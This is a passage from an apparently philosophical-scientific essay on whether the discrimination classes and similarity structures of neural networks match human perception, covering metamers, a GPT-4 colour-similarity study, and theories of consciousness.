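The comparison could also be unfair because much of the mismatch comes from invariances peculiar to one network, and each person might have such invariances too. An image could look exactly like a bear to one person and like static to everyone else. Nobody would have found it, because synthesizing it would require access to that person's brain activity and the connections that produce it.

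Feather and colleagues reply that adversarial training and reduced aliasing made networks' invariances less idiosyncratic, so a system can recognize things without having many idiosyncratic ones. This shows that such invariances are partly avoidable, but it doesn't show that human vision lacks them. Evolution and experience might have removed them, or they might remain because the images that would reveal them almost never occur.

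Agreement between people does not rule out metamers private to one person. People agreed with one another more than with networks about the images that Reznik and colleagues synthesized, but those images were synthesized from networks. Networks also often agree about images until someone synthesizes one to match a particular network. The search by Kamao and colleagues, which changes a photograph until a participant notices, could compare the boundaries of different people's discrimination classes. But it would explore only the area near the photograph, and a private metamer might be very far away.

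If people have private invariances, unrecognizable metamers alone would not distinguish networks from people. Researchers would have to compare how many such invariances each has and how far they extend.

### Agreement about colours and objects

Networks trained to recognize objects or speech, locate sounds, or judge pitch often behave much like people on natural stimuli. Researchers have also compared how people and AI models arrange stimuli by similarity. These arrangements are closer to a quality space than recognition scores are.

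In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) studied 93 colours. They asked 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness to rate how dissimilar pairs of colours looked, from 0 to 7, and averaged the ratings within each group. They also asked GPT-3.5 and an early version of GPT-4 to rate every pair, giving each colour as a hex code, the six-character code used to specify colours on web pages.

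The usual comparison correlates two sets of ratings, assuming that red for one group corresponds to red for the other. Kawakita and colleagues also removed the labels and tried to recover them from the ratings alone. Suppose people rate red and orange 1 apart, orange and blue 5 apart, and red and blue 6 apart. If a model rates three unlabelled colours p, q and r so that p and q are 6 apart, q and r are 1 apart, and p and r are 5 apart, then q must be red, r orange and p blue. For 93 colours, the method searches for the assignment Γ that minimizes

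Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

where Dᵢⱼ is the difference between colours i and j for one group, D′ₖₗ is the difference between k and l for the other, and Γᵢₖ is the weight the method gives to matching i with k. These are the results for each comparison with typical viewers, where guessing would match about one colour:

| Compared with typical viewers | Correlation | Colours matched, out of 93 |
|---|---|---|
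| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 |
| LAB, a standard colour-difference measure | 0.71 | 4 |
| RGB, the values sent to a screen | 0.60 | 5 |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7 |

LAB's correlation was nearly as high as GPT-4's, yet it matched almost none of the colours. A correlation can be high because broad groups, such as the reds, agree even when the finer arrangement differs. The count of exact matches can understate agreement because it gives no credit for near misses, and GPT-3.5 often matched a colour with one of its neighbours.

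GPT-4's result does not show that the model perceives colours as people do. The instructions mentioned that people had described the colours by their hex codes, so the model may have drawn on what people write about colour. A version that was given coloured patches produced similar results, with slightly fewer matches. Kawakita and colleagues note that they could not examine GPT-4's internal representations.

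In the text version, a model could also rate the similarity of colours much as people do while its exact discrimination classes were nothing like theirs. The codes FF0000 and FE0000 specify two reds that differ by one step out of 255, which people can hardly tell apart. For a language model the two codes are different prompts, and Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost always produce different activations.

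Later work extends such comparisons to images. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025) reports agreement with human perception for models that process pictures and text, and *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) reports that very coarse training goals can produce such agreement. A coarse goal requires a network to distinguish fewer things, so there is no obvious reason it would make the network's discrimination classes smaller.

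Some of the agreement comes from fitting. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) compared how networks arrange 1,854 images of objects before and after applying a linear transformation fitted to people's choices of the odd one out of three. Before fitting, the correlations between different networks' arrangements were typically 0.2 to 0.5. Fitting made the arrangements much more alike.

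Fitting a transformation of a network's features to human similarity judgments can't remove an exact metamer, because the transformation gives the same output for images that have the same features. The transformed features may reproduce the human judgments well, but every class of exact metamers is still at least as large as before.

Human similarity judgments also have no single fixed structure for a network to match. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites Amos Tversky's evidence that these judgments depend on context and can be asymmetric, so people may judge A to be more like B than B is like A. Distances in an ordinary space are always symmetric, but Robert Nosofsky later showed that such a space can still predict judgments well if the weight of each dimension varies with the context.

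### How agreement on a sample can hide different classes

The earlier example of bear outlines and fur applies to similarity too. Suppose a person responds only to an image's outline and a network only to its texture:

| Image | Outline | Texture | Person's response | Network's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Photograph B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Photograph C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
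| Synthesized image D | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The distances between the three photographs are the same for the person and the network, so any test of similarity on them would give a perfect score. Yet the person cannot distinguish D from A, and the network cannot distinguish D from C. Testing more photographs would not reveal this mismatch if outline and texture always varied together in them.

A small sample can represent colours much better than it can represent images. Colours vary along only three dimensions, so 93 of them give four or five steps along each, and perceived colour changes gradually between the steps. A similar grid for images with 150,528 values each would need at least 4 to the power 150,528 images. Agreement about 1,854 photographs may predict agreement about other photographs, but it is very little evidence about images that aren't photographs.

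Agreement about natural stimuli is enough for some purposes, such as predicting which photographs people will find similar. It is less useful for identifying what a system responds to, because outline and texture give the same distances in the example. Neuroscientists face this problem too. Fleming and Shea explain that researchers can decode colours from activity in both V1 and V4, but that only V4's activity reflects the arrangement of the colour quality space. This is evidence that V4 contributes to colour experience, but another area could match that arrangement for the tested colours and differ for others.

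Model and human discrimination also sometimes differ on natural images. CLIP, for example, gives very similar embeddings to some pairs of photographs that people easily tell apart.

### Whether distant differences affect each experience

If a network had experiences, its response to static might affect what it is like for it to see an ordinary photograph of a bear. That depends on how a quality space contributes to experience. The quality-space hypothesis holds that relations of similarity are part of what an experience is like, and Fleming and Shea distinguish two versions of it.

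The *instantiated relations* version counts only relations between experiences that a subject actually has. Fleming and Shea compare an experience to the mercury in a thermometer, whose level is one of many possible levels but does not represent the others. In the *whole-structure* version, every possible position in the space contributes to each experience. They compare this to the blue dot on a phone's map, which shows where the user is in relation to everything else on the map. Removing a distant part of the map would change what the dot represents, even if the dot stayed in place. Similarly, a creature that could only ever experience one flash of light would not experience it as any particular colour.

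If the whole-structure version is right, a difference anywhere in the space affects every experience. A network that agreed with people about bears but arranged other things differently would still experience bears differently from people. Likewise, a person who could not tell blues apart would experience red differently, which Rosenthal's local account denies. In the instantiated relations version, a difference concerning static need not affect experience until static is present.

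However, a metamer does not by itself show that two quality spaces differ in structure. A metamer shares the position of its reference stimulus, so it adds no new position and changes no distance. In the table of outlines and textures, the person and the network both have positions at 0, 1 and 3, with or without image D. They differ only in which position D occupies. To find a difference in structure, researchers need a position that only one system has, or a distance that differs between them. For instance, people have a position for static that is far from any animal's. A network might also have such a position and put ordinary static there, even though it puts one synthesized patch with the bears.

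Fleming and Shea propose testing the two versions by altering the structure of a brain's activation space and then recreating the original local pattern of activity. The whole-structure version predicts that the experience will still differ from the original. They cite suggestive evidence from training that strengthened the connections between two points in the visual field and changed the distance people perceived between other, untrained points. This does not meet the conditions of the proposed test, because the training may also have changed the local activity.

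Researchers could easily perform the manipulation in a feedforward network by removing part of an early stage and restoring the original activations at a later one. Every response after that point would be the same as before, so the network's behaviour could not show whether an experience had changed.

Theories of consciousness also constrain the choice. Rosenthal's theory fits the instantiated relations version, because people can appreciate how two qualities compare when both occur at once. Some other theories hold that a further state must reproduce a sensory state's content to make it conscious. Fleming and Shea think the whole-structure version is hard to combine with any such theory, because the further state would have to reproduce the whole quality space. They see a similar difficulty for perceptual reality monitoring, the theory behind the quality-space indicator HOT-4.

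### What the mismatch cannot show about consciousness

On higher-order theories, a state is conscious only if its subject is in some way aware of being in it. In *Rosenthal's Representationalism*, Berger and Brown describe Rosenthal's accounts of mental qualities and of consciousness as independent but complementary theories. A network could therefore have a rich quality space, human-like or not, without having any conscious states.

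Rosenthal uses an experiment by John Grimes to argue that mental qualities can even differ from a person's awareness of them. Grimes changed pictures while people's eyes were moving, when almost no visual information reaches the cortex. In one case, 18% of people missed a change from green to red in a prominent object. Rosenthal reasons that these people had a mental quality of red after the change but remained aware of seeing green. On this view, even a complete map of someone's mental qualities would not show how things seem to that person.

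Rosenthal suggests using missed changes to look for consciousness in animals that cannot report their experiences. If an animal fails to respond to a change but another test shows that it registered the change, the best explanation may be that it perceived the change unconsciously and normally perceives things consciously. Vision-language models show a similar pattern when their encoders preserve a difference that does not affect their answers. But a simpler explanation for the models' behavior is that the language part makes poor use of the encoder's output. The test therefore works only if researchers can rule out such explanations.

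A mismatch with human discrimination also doesn't show that a system experiences nothing. Yetter-Chappell notes that barn owls locate sounds to within 2 or 3 degrees and that dogs can tell which nostril a smell reached. Their discriminations differ greatly from ours, but this is no reason to doubt that they hear and smell things.

The colour study shows especially clearly that resemblance to typical human judgments is a poor measure of experience. After reading the colours' codes, GPT-4 matched typical viewers on 85 of 93 colours, while people with red-green colour blindness matched typical viewers on only seven. By that measure, a language model that had seen none of the colours would be a better candidate for colour experience than colour-blind people who were looking at them.
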